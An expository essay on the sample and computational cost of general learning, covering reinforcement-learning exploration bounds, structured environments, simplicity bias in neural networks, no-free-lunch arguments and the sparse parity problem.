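There are 2^30 possible sequences, or about a billion. At one press a minute, each attempt takes half an hour, and a robot that pressed buttons at random would need about 61,000 years on average. Many practical programs choose the action with the best record so far and occasionally a random one. Until the door has opened once, no action has a better record than any other, so these programs explore nearly at random too. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes this method as inefficient for one-step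 choices but "disastrous" for a combination lock, where the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The lock has only 32 states, though, and a robot that can tell them apart needs far less time. It repeats the presses that have worked, and where it has already pressed the wrong button, it presses the other. It learns the right button for one more step from each failed attempt, so it will open the door within 31 attempts, or less than 16 hours.

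The general version of this method is called optimism. The robot adds a bonus to its estimate of each action's value, and the bonus shrinks as it gains experience with that action. Actions it knows little about get larger bonuses, so it seeks them out, even if it has to repeat a long sequence of familiar moves to reach them. The lecture notes show that with optimism, the amount of experience the robot needs to learn is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps.

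*PC-PG* (2020), a paper on exploration, tests learning programs on a harder lock. The first move takes the agent into one of two chains, and a random sequence of H moves has only a 10^(−H) chance of reaching the high reward at the end of a chain. Each correct move carries a penalty of 1/H, while a move into a dead end carries none, so an agent that follows its immediate rewards learns to give up quickly. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, but nothing marks which is which, so an agent that has opened one lock must still go back and open the other. The number of states still grows only in proportion to H, so the task is manageable for an agent that explores patiently and keeps track of where it has been.

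Someone else's experience can also replace exploration. One recording of a person opening the first door would show the robot all 30 presses. Steier describes how learning from fixed records depends on coverage, which is how well the records represent the states that a good policy visits. If the records leave out some of those states, no number of them guarantees an improvement without further assumptions. For example, records of people who always shut the fridge don't show what happens when it stays open.

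### Why acting costs more than predicting

The robot opened the door quickly because it could see its progress. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) ask what an agent can do if it knows only that its environment is one of N candidates, which may be of any kind.

Their agent learns by comparing rewards. It can't count how often one state follows another, because in arbitrary environments no history ever repeats. At each step, it looks for the policy whose expected reward differs most between two remaining candidates. If the difference is large, the agent follows that policy for a while, and the reward it receives counts as evidence against one of the two. The agent discards a candidate once the evidence against it is strong enough. When the remaining candidates roughly agree, it acts as if the first of them were true.

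This agent does noticeably worse than the best policy on at most about N log²N steps, ignoring a factor of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) and some smaller terms. Lattimore and colleagues also show that for some lists of candidates no agent can do much better. Their example is essentially a machine with N buttons, one of which gives slightly more reward than the others. The candidates differ only in which button that is. Pressing one button gives the agent no information about the rest, so it has to try nearly all of them.

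A predictor does far better with the same number of candidates, N. If all of them are deterministic, it can predict whatever most of the remaining candidates predict. It then makes at most log₂N mistakes, by the same halving argument that applied to Solomonoff's predictor.

If it takes b bits to name one candidate, there are N = 2^b candidates. The predictor makes at most b mistakes, while the agent may need around 2^b steps. For the 50-bit rule about spoiled milk, the predictor's limit was 50 mistakes. An agent that had to find the one right button among 2^50 could need more than 10^15 presses, which would take about two billion years at one press a minute.

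The difference arises because a predictor that makes a mistake sees what actually happened and can check it against every candidate, while an agent that presses a wrong button learns only that this button was wrong. A preference for simple environments doesn't remove the difference, because there can be very many environments with short descriptions. Lattimore and colleagues report that no finite bound holds for the class of all computable environments, which is the class AIXI considers.

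However, learning to act sometimes takes few attempts even when there are many candidate environments. We could treat each of the door's 2^30 possible combinations as a separate candidate environment, but the robot needed at most 31 attempts because each button it tested eliminated half of the remaining combinations. If it found out only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, each failed attempt would eliminate just one combination, and the robot could again need about a billion attempts.

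Lattimore and colleagues make the same observation about Markov decision processes. If we treat every possible process with S states as a separate candidate, their bound grows exponentially in S, although the amount of experience actually needed grows at most quadratically. This is because what happens in one state is evidence about a large share of the candidates at once. The amount of experience needed to learn to act therefore depends less on the number of candidates than on how many of them one experience can rule out.

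### Removing the number of states from the cost

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, compare a few basic ways to learn a policy for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps. Testing every policy on a list takes data in proportion to the length of the list. Learning about every state-action pair takes data in proportion to SA. Acting at random and using the results to judge all the listed policies together takes data in proportion to A^H. Without further assumptions, there are problems for which no method needs much less data than the most efficient of these.

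Acting at random is useful when tasks are short. The robot tries many random sequences of actions and records what it sensed and the rewards it received. To judge a policy, it averages the rewards from the sequences that match what the policy would have done, and corrects for how rarely such matches occur. The same records can be used to judge every policy, so the number of sequences needed grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. It doesn't depend on the number of sensors. But matches become rarer as tasks get longer, because there are more possible sequences. With four actions, there are 64 sequences of three steps, about a million of ten steps, and about 10^18 of thirty steps.

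Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng made a similar trade in 1999 with a planning method called sparse sampling, which needs a simulator. From its present state, the robot simulates each action several times, then does the same from each state it reaches, until it has looked a set number of steps ahead. This number is called the horizon. With four actions and ten samples of each, looking three steps ahead takes about 64,000 simulated moves, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10^16. The number of simulated moves grows exponentially with the horizon, but it doesn't depend on the total number of states, because the robot only considers states that come up in its simulations. The method therefore suits tasks with short horizons, such as not dropping a cup, but not tasks where the robot has to connect the open fridge in the morning with the spoiled milk in the afternoon.

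Learning longer tasks requires assumptions about the world. One is that a small number of hidden situations produce a large number of observations. A robot's camera with ten by ten black-or-white pixels can produce 2^100 pictures, but the robot may only need to distinguish 1,000 situations. Researchers call such a world a block Markov decision process if each picture can come from only one situation. The learner also needs a list of possible ways to translate pictures into situations that includes the right one. It can then learn from an amount of data that grows polynomially with the number of situations, actions and steps, and logarithmically with the length of the list.

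Another assumption is that each part of the world depends directly on only a few others. In a factored Markov decision process, the state is a list of variables, such as a robot's sensor readings, and each new reading depends on the action and a handful of current readings. If each sensor's next reading depends on five current ones, a robot with 30 sensors has 30 × 2^5 × 4 = 3,840 table entries to fill in, compared with more than four billion state-action pairs. The fly on the window doesn't multiply the number of entries, because it doesn't affect the fridge.

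The robot may have to discover which five readings matter. Lattimore and colleagues note that in 2009 Carlos Diuk, Lihong Li and Bethany Leffler showed that an agent can choose the best of N predictors with about N log N units of experience, and applied this to finding the structure of factored worlds. There are 142,506 ways to choose five sensors out of 30, so N log N is about 1.7 million. That is a lot of experience, but the robot doesn't need to know anything about kitchens in advance.

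A learner can also make assumptions about good behaviour without describing how the world works. Mou, Wen and Chen (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, assume that the best policy belongs to a known class. They measure the class by its eluder dimension, which is roughly the greatest number of situations one can list so that the right action in each doesn't follow from the right actions in those before it. Apart from logarithms, the number of samples the learner needs is proportional to

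H × (eluder dimension) × (1/Δ² + 1/ε),

where Δ is the smallest advantage of the best action over any other action the class allows. The bound also requires a simulator. For a robot with two actions and 30 sensors, Mou and colleagues' results imply that the policies using at most five sensors have an eluder dimension of at most 174,437. The robot has about a billion states, so this is a large saving.

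The table below compares how these quantities grow. The alternative assumptions are that 1,000 hidden situations are enough, that each new reading depends on five present ones, and that the best policy uses at most five sensors. The first three rows are for four actions and the last is for two.

| What the data requirement grows with | 20 sensors | 30 sensors | 40 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs, with no structure | 4.2 million | 4.3 billion | 4.4 trillion |
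| Pairs of hidden situation and action | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Table entries in a factored world | 2,560 | 3,840 | 5,120 |
| Eluder dimension of five-sensor policies, at most | 21,700 | 174,437 | 760,099 |

The rows count different things, and each method multiplies its count by different factors, so we can't tell from the rows which method would be fastest. But only the count in the first row grows exponentially.

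Using structure doesn't always reduce the number of attempts needed in small worlds. Steier reports a bound of about d³H⁴/ε² attempts when d known features describe each combination of state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. With 100 features, ten steps and an error of 0.1, this gives 10^12, more than the 4 × 10^11 for a robot that treats its 2^20 states separately. With 30 sensors, that robot needs 4 × 10^14 attempts, while the bound for 100 features is still 10^12.

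These results bear on the 2008 writer's fourth premise, that only strong assumptions about a domain can keep the resources needed for learning from growing exponentially. An engineer who chooses 100 features for a kitchen has supplied much of what the writer thought a builder must supply. But the assumptions that a few hidden situations are enough, or that each reading depends on a few others, are not specific to kitchens. They can still be hard biases, as the five-sensor limit is. With them, a learner can avoid exponential growth in the data it needs without assuming anything specific to a domain, provided that its world has the right form.

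### Where structure is not enough

Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2020 that a good description of each situation can be far from enough for a robot to learn to act well. A maze illustrates their result. It forks in two at each of 30 steps and its paths never rejoin, so it has 2^30 exits, one of which contains a reward of 1.

Each place in the maze is described by a list of 10,000 random numbers. The lists are long enough that any two of the billion exits have almost unrelated descriptions. At each level of the maze, some weighted sum of these numbers gives the correct value of every place to within 0.1. This sum is 1 on the path to the reward and close to 0 everywhere else. But the robot doesn't know the weights, and when it finds an exit without a reward, it learns almost nothing about the others, so it still has to search the exits more or less one by one.

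Learning can require exponentially many samples even when the weighted sums have no errors. In 2021, Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved an exponential lower bound for problems in which the values of the best policy are exactly linear in known features. The bound grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller result, and it holds even if the learner has a simulator.

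The bound that Steier reports for linear features avoids this because it assumes that the transitions are linear as well as the best policy's values. Under this much stronger assumption, what happens after one action is informative about what happens after others. An engineer who relies on the bound has to check that the assumption holds. Steier warns that applying the bound to whatever features a deep neural network produces can create false confidence, and recommends testing whether the errors on fresh data grow with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues also note that guarantees which depend on an accurate model can break down after even a mild mismatch.

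The policy-based results also have limits. One of the simplest kinds of rule that engineers use is a threshold rule, such as "vacuum when a weighted sum of the readings passes a threshold". Mou and colleagues point out that if the readings can be any real numbers, the class of such rules can have an infinite eluder dimension, which makes their bound useless for it.

A simulator can also make more difference than it did for separate states. Jia and colleagues measure a class of policies by its spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies could reach at any one step of a world without chance. A learner with a simulator can find a nearly best policy in the class with a reasonable amount of data if and only if this number is reasonably small. They also found a class with a small spanning capacity for which a learner without a simulator needs an amount of data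 that grows faster than any polynomial. A robot in a real kitchen has no simulator unless it first learns an accurate model of the kitchen.

Learning is also harder when sensors don't reveal the state. For worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can't observe directly, Lattimore and colleagues mention exponential bounds on learning and call them essentially unimprovable. The combination lock that gives no sign of progress is an example. A general-purpose robot will face problems like this, but so will a specialist, and a human can't guess a 30-step combination either. If these problems are rare or unimportant, a learner can fail at them and still be general over the tasks of this world.

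### Many goals and many kitchens

So far the robot has had one goal, but a general robot needs to pursue many. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has M known goals in a single world and must find a nearly optimal policy for each. Apart from some smaller logarithmic factors, it needs

SAH³ log M / ε²

attempts. For 1,000 goals, log M is about 7. The robot therefore needs roughly seven times as much experience as it would for one goal, instead of the 1,000 times it would need if it learned each goal separately.

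The reduction is possible because opening the fridge has the same effect whatever the robot's goal is. The agent keeps one record of what its actions do and uses it for every goal. For each goal, it computes an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well its policies perform, and it practises more often on goals where the two estimates are far apart.

If the goals are unknown during exploration and could be anything, the exploration required rises to about S²AH³/ε². For the robot with 2^20 states, that is about a million times what a single goal requires. Chen and Zhang adapt earlier proofs to show that this difference is unavoidable. It closely parallels the contrast between general and universal intelligence, because preparing for a long list of goals takes little more exploration than preparing for one, while preparing for every conceivable goal takes vastly more. But both requirements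 grow with the number of states, so preparing for a long list of goals is practical only in a world with few enough states for the robot to learn about.

A general robot must also work in kitchens that behave differently. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several worlds it is in. Suppose two worlds require different actions in the same state, and every good policy has to pass through that state. The paper proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both worlds, its memory must differ between them when it reaches that state, so it can't choose its actions from its current readings alone.

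They tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach. In one version of the world, the "up" action moves it up, while in the other it moves it down, and nothing in the corridor shows the agent which version it is in. An agent without memory that always commits to an arm can be right only half the time. The memoryless agent they trained succeeded in only 19 per cent of its tests, because its training at the fork was contradictory and it often failed to choose an arm.

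A program that also received its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88 per cent, while recurrent networks, which maintain a memory of the whole episode, succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent. A memoryless program that was given the version succeeded every time. A recurrent network given the version succeeded in only 78 per cent, which suggests that the recurrent networks failed largely because they are hard to train. These are averages over only eight training runs, so the smaller differences between programs may be due to chance.

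Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the version of the world from each program's internal activity. When a program first reached the fork, they could do no better than chance. After it had entered an arm and come back, they could identify the version 97 to 100 per cent of the time for the programs with memory, but still only half the time for the one without. To learn which version it was in, a program had to make a move whose result it couldn't predict and then remember what happened.

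This partly supports the 2008 writer's second premise, since a general agent can't ignore its past. But an agent in ForkWorld needs only one bit to remember which version it is in, and a robot could record which of 1,000 known kitchens it was in with ten bits. The robot with 20 sensors could have 2^60 histories after only three readings. Under the theorem, an agent must keep the distinctions that change what it should do, but can forget the others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find those distinctions, or a limit on how much experience that takes.

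## Whether real tasks share enough structure for one learner

One mild bias can suit tasks involving kitchens, proteins and planets only if those tasks share some structure. The no free lunch theorems don't show whether they do, and the results on learning to act show only how much easier learning could be for a robot if its world had the right structure. We need evidence about real tasks to find out whether they have such structure.

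### When similar situations have similar answers

One very mild assumption is smoothness, which means that similar situations have similar answers. Suppose the household robot has to estimate how fresh some food is from d readings, such as its temperature and age, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. With smoothness s = 1, a small change in the readings changes the answer at most in proportion. With higher values of s, the slope of the function also changes gradually. Apart from constants, the lowest average squared error that any method can guarantee after n noisy examples is

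n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

*Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) credits this rate to the statistician Charles Stone in 1982.

For example, suppose s = 1 and the target squared error is 0.01, which means that the robot is typically off by 0.1. The robot can divide the range of each of the d readings into ten, which gives 10^d cells, and within each cell the answer varies by only about 0.1. If the noise in one example has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 examples reduces it to 0.1. The robot therefore needs 100 examples in every cell, or 10^(d+2) in total. At one example a minute, two readings require 10,000 examples and about a week, while ten readings require 10^12 examples and about 1.9 million years.

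Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. The 2008 mailing-list writer complained of the same exponential growth, but with on/off sensors instead of continuous readings. Greater smoothness helps, but with s = 2 the robot still needs about 10^7 examples for ten readings and 10^17 for thirty.

### Rules built from small parts

The robot may not have to treat all ten readings together. It could combine the temperature and the time out of the fridge into an estimate of bacterial growth, the smell and the colour into a second estimate, and then combine the two estimates, so that each step has only two inputs.

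In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) works out how much a deep neural network can gain from this. Such a network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the values it receives, and training adjusts the weights. If the true function is a composition of smooth parts, the network's error falls at the rate for the hardest part, regardless of the total number of inputs. The table gives the approximate number of examples needed for a squared error of 0.01.

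| Number of readings | Smooth, s = 1 | Smooth, s = 2 | Made of two-input parts, each with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^7 | 10^4 |
| 30 | 10^32 | 10^17 | 10^4 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The constants in the last column depend on the number of parts and how they fit together, so a robot with 30 readings may need far more than 10^4 examples. A rough step can also magnify errors in the estimates that feed into it. If a two-input part with s = 1 feeds into a step with s = 1/2, the number of examples needed rises from about 10^4 to 10^6.

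The learner also has to be able to use the structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs, and compares networks with wavelet methods, which add up fixed local patterns. With ten inputs and s = 1, his rates imply about 10^3 examples for a network and at least 10^12 for a wavelet method. The fact that only the sum matters doesn't have to be built into the network. But the theorem assumes that training finds a network that fits the data almost as well as any network of the permitted size, and doesn't show that ordinary training can do this.

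Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nearly every practical task has this kind of structure. They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from parts that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of variables, and if the number of parts grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this form. The proof turns the program into a circuit whose parts are logic gates, each with only a few inputs.

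They combine this with a 2017 result on network size by one of them, Tomaso Poggio, and his colleagues. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's structure needs about d × ε^(−2). With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^10 parameters for the first network and 1,000 for the second.

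The theorem covers so much that it explains little about learning. An encryption program also runs quickly, so it too consists of small parts, but its output is designed to look random to anyone without the key. Danhofer and colleagues accept that a function with a sparse form is easy to represent but not necessarily easy to learn. They leave open which arrangements of parts a learner can discover from examples, whether standard training can discover them without extra help, and which arrangement a network will learn when several are possible.

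Danhofer and colleagues also note that hints make the search easier. A learner can acquire the parts one at a time if the training data include examples of each. A householder might explain to the robot that the milk has been warm for six hours, that bacteria have therefore multiplied, and that it should throw the milk out. They suggest that written text contains many such intermediate steps, which may help explain why language models can reason. In image recognition, the builders put the hint in the network's design. Convolutional networks, the standard design for many years, first combine each pixel only with its neighbours, and Danhofer and colleagues attribute much of these networks' success to this restriction.

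### Physical reasons to expect structure

The assumption about neighbouring pixels works because of how the physical world behaves. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) consider a network that tells cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs. If each photograph has a million pixels of 256 shades, an arbitrary rule would need an entry for each of the 256^1,000,000 possible images, yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters do this well. Lin and colleagues argue that the laws of physics produce only a tiny fraction of all possible data, and that networks happen to be suited to much the same fraction.

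Lin and colleagues give the example of a microphone that records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. Suppose a formula gives the logarithm of any recording's probability and contains no products of more than two pressures. Such a formula has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments affect each other directly, about 2,000 remain, and if the same law also holds at every moment, three remain. Lin and colleagues find all three simplifications throughout physics, where the basic equations rarely multiply more than four quantities together.

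Lin and colleagues add that the world produces data in stages. In their simplified account of a photograph, the choice between cat and dog determines the probable colouring, shape and posture, these determine a picture, and then a background is added. A classifier can work backwards through these stages one at a time, and a deep network can do this layer by layer. Depth can also greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. They prove that multiplying n numbers in a single hidden layer takes 2^n units, which is about a billion for 30 numbers. A deep network that multiplies them two at a time needs only about four units for each multiplication, or roughly 120 in total.

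Kitchens and proteins obey the same physics, which is a good reason to expect some shared structure. But Lin and colleagues point out that simple laws can produce complicated data when an observer misses some of the variables or sees them only after a transformation. A robot that can't see inside a milk carton may therefore face a complicated problem even though the chemistry inside follows simple laws. LeCun's shuffled optic nerve is an example of a transformation, since it destroys the local structure of the picture without changing the world. Lin and colleagues also set aside how quickly a network can learn its parameters. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether simplicity in their sense is the same as having a short symbolic description.

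### Compressing real data

Structure makes data compressible, and in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this to test whether real tasks have any. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to yes-or-no labels. Recording the correct label takes 0.15 bits if the model gave it a probability of 90 per cent, and 3.3 bits if the model gave it 10 per cent. If the model makes every prediction with 90 per cent confidence and is right nine times out of ten, a million labels take about 469,000 bits plus the length of the model, instead of a million bits.

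They use the same idea to prove a new no free lunch theorem. If fair coin flips decide all n labels, then with high probability every model needs, on average, at least

1 − (K + 2 log₂K + c)/n

bits per label, where K is the model's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant that also depends on how high the probability has to be. With a million labels, a model of 10,000 bits can't get below about 0.99 bits, so it does hardly better than guessing. If a short model could do better, it would compress random labels, and counting shows that hardly any random strings can be compressed.

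Wolpert's theorem is about averages, but this theorem applies to almost every random labelling individually. It also shows that learning is impossible in these cases because the labels have no short description. Compressing a real dataset's labels shows that this obstacle is absent.

Goldblum and colleagues did this with small networks trained on tables of data and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. They added up the bits for the labels, the network's parameters and the code needed for decompression. For the photographs and most of the tables, the total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels. They used equal numbers of examples of each label in the tables, so the saving there couldn't come from one label being more common.

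They also compressed the inputs. An ordinary compression program shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data, so much of the saving came from the order of the text.

These results show that real data do not resemble the typical case in the no free lunch theorems. This is a modest conclusion, since few people believe that reviews or photographs are random. Two datasets can be compressible for different reasons, so we also need to know whether one learner can find the structure in both.

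### An image network reading tables

Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training a learner on data it was not designed for. They took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which was no help because the order of a table's columns is arbitrary. The networks still predicted well on new rows.

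To explain this, they used a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for all models at once:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

K is now the length of the model's code, in a scheme where no code is the beginning of another. For a model of 2,000 bits trained on 50,000 examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. The trained networks were so compressible that the bound came close to their actual error on new data. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains nearly all of this success.

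The experiment is evidence against the claim that a useful learner needs strong assumptions about its domain. It shows that a network designed for pictures can learn from tables, but not that it learns from them as well as a method designed for tables. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes an argument that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for tables. In *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, Xiao and Pennington (2022) compared several network designs and found learning was most efficient when the learner's symmetries matched those of the data, and much worse when they didn't. A mild bias may therefore be enough to learn something in many domains, though a closer match greatly reduces the data needed.

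### Choosing among 100 million models

A general system could also look for the closer match itself. Goldblum and colleagues imagine using cross-validation, with 20,000 examples held back, to choose among 100 million models. Even with so many candidates, luck is unlikely to make the chosen model look much better than it is. They calculate that, with more than 99 per cent probability, its error on new data will exceed its error on the held-back examples by less than 3.4 percentage points.

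Their formula gives about 2.4 points, so the claim holds comfortably. The formula depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so even 10^16 candidates would raise the figure only to about 3.2 points. This strengthens the earlier argument for cross-validation, because a short description can specify a model's design. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image classifier close to the state of the art whose code fits into 280 characters. Choosing reliably among all designs of that length would require only tens of thousands of examples.

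It would need an absurd amount of computation, however, and they call even the version with 100 million models impractical.

Building one flexible learner with a soft bias towards simple solutions takes fewer resources. Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with a larger one called ViT, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. ImageNet contains many more photographs than the other two collections.

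| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, with a penalty for using ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and lost three points on the third. It adapted to the amount of data without anyone having to choose between the networks, but it required training and running both. All three tasks involve photographs, so the result is weaker evidence about breadth than the experiment with tables.

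### Whether networks prefer simplicity before training

Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a simplicity preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas (for example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15) and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the formula, much as in Solomonoff's prior, and the larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly.

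Those models had already been trained on a great deal of text, so they might have learned the preference from it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used untrained copies of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random parameters, to generate a million sequences of ten symbols. Sequences that repeated a short pattern came up more often than complicated ones. But with sequences of 100 symbols, the effect was tiny. The average complexity was about 98.0 for the untrained models and 98.4 for purely random sequences, while trained models averaged between 46 and 61. The small difference for untrained models is statistically reliable because the comparison used 100,000 sequences from each source. Still, most of the preference in these longer sequences came from training on text, which suggests that a learner can acquire much of this bias from data.

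Other kinds of network start with a much stronger preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied yes-or-no rules for seven on/off inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible rules. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. As a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they measured how far a standard method could compress each rule's list of 128 answers.

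With ordinary settings, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability that the network computed a particular rule. Each extra bit also doubles the number of rules, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about equally likely to compute a rule at every level of complexity. The cancellation has to be nearly exact. If each extra bit divided the probability by 1.5 instead of 2, rules that were 100 bits more complex would together be three trillion times as probable, and a learner would almost always find a complicated one.

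Mingard and colleagues weakened the network's preference for simple rules by increasing the spread of the random parameters. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but there were so many complex rules that the weakened network usually produced a complex one. They trained the original and weakened networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. When the true rule was simple, the weakened network made many more mistakes than the original. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all rules fitting the training data did no better than guessing, as the no free lunch theorems predict.

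This design changes the preference for simplicity and measures the effect, which is better than only observing that successful networks find simple rules. In an earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues reported a similar pattern with photographs and handwritten digits. Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity did worse, and the gap shrank when the researchers replaced some labels with wrong ones.

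They also compared soft biases with hard ones by discarding every rule above a fixed limit on complexity. If the limit was below the complexity of the true rule, the learners typically couldn't fit even the training data. The limit worked best when it equalled the true complexity, which a real learner wouldn't know. But raising it further made little difference to the network with the strong preference for simple rules, which kept finding them even though complex ones were now allowed. Here a soft bias gave the benefit of a hard one without excluding any rules, contrary to the 2008 writer's view that an efficient learner must have permanent limits.

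### How simplicity can mislead

The simplest rule that fits the data can still be wrong. A robot might learn to vacuum whenever the carpet looks dark, because most of its examples of dirty floors came from the evening. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains when a network will replace such a shortcut. In its theory, a learner minimizes the length of its rule plus the number of bits needed to record the data using that rule. If a rule about crumbs takes 400 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it becomes better after 4,000 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks changed their rules in the order the theory predicts.

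More data doesn't always improve the rule a network learns, though. Marty and colleagues find that it can lead the network to pick up complex but unreliable cues, and that limiting the data then works better. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only to the extent that simple rules stay true in new situations. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise argues that the role of this preference varies even among image tasks.

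*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises the deeper objection that recent accounts of neural networks lack a proof that simplicity leads to good generalization. Classical learning theory proves that a small enough set of candidate models generalizes well, but the recent accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training finds. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use does apply to single models, but it would hold equally well for any weighting of the models fixed before seeing the data, including one that favoured complicated models. Simplicity has special value because short models are observed to fit real data well, so the argument depends on which data we observe.

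### Who chose the data

People record things that they expect to be useful for prediction, and a dataset is more likely to become a standard test if a program has learned something from it, so published datasets aren't a random sample of possible tasks. Suppose that only 100 out of 1,000 possible tasks have structure that a network can find, and that researchers publish datasets for all of these but for only ten of the others. Then 91 per cent of published datasets would be learnable, although only 10 per cent of the tasks were. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their findings hold for all datasets.

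How much this selection matters depends on why people made it. If people collect data about clicks and airline delays because they care about them, the selection is harmless, since a general intelligence is supposed to handle the tasks people care about. But dropping tasks because earlier programs failed at them biases the evidence. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks across many sciences reveals something deep about the structure of nature, but that success could partly reflect which scientific problems researchers chose to attempt.

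People also put structure into data when they crop photographs, choose a table's columns, and decide which labels make sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* contrasts the view that such processing creates the structure with the view that the structure already exists in the world at the scale we observe. If processing creates much of the structure, a robot that learns directly from its sensors will get less orderly data than a benchmark provides, and the people who prepared the benchmark have supplied some of the assumptions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to list tasks before knowing whether any program could learn them, then test one learner on raw data from all of them.

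A network can fail to learn a rule even when the rule is short and made of small parts. Suppose the robot should sound an alarm whenever an odd number of its 30 sensors are on. It could compute the answer in 29 steps with two inputs each, using a one-line program. But *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which the usual training methods essentially failed to learn rules of this kind from a sample of the cases. A short description therefore isn't enough to make a task learnable by a network, and we can't tell from the datasets people have collected how many useful tasks lack the other structure that networks need.

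## Whether computation stays intractable when data suffice

Examples of the odd-number alarm are enough to identify its rule, but the usual training methods can't find that rule with a reasonable amount of computation. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXItl have the same weakness in an extreme form.

### Ten sensors out of a hundred

Suppose the household robot has 100 sensors, and the alarm should sound when an odd number of a certain ten are on. Computer scientists call the problem of finding those ten sensors "sparse parity". There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten sensors out of 100. On random readings, a wrong choice predicts the alarm correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong choice survives is at most about 1 in 67,000.

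A computer that tests a billion choices a second would need nearly five hours to test them all. If the robot had 1,000 sensors, ten of which mattered, 100 examples would still be enough data, but the search would take more than eight million years.

Algebra gives the answer much faster. Write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and let s₁ be 1 if the first sensor matters and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. Each example is then an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three sensors, suppose the readings 110 and 011 set off the alarm and 111 doesn't:

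s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which means the first and third sensors matter. For 1,000 sensors, the same procedure needs slightly more than 1,000 examples and about a billion simple operations, which take a computer around a second.

This shortcut fails if some of the labels are wrong. The procedure adds equations to one another, so a single wrong label can spoil the whole solution. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels are all right is about 1 in 6 × 10^45. Even so, 400 examples are enough to identify the right choice of sensors, because it agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels and a wrong one agrees with about half. But no known method finds it in polynomial time when the number of relevant sensors can grow with the total.

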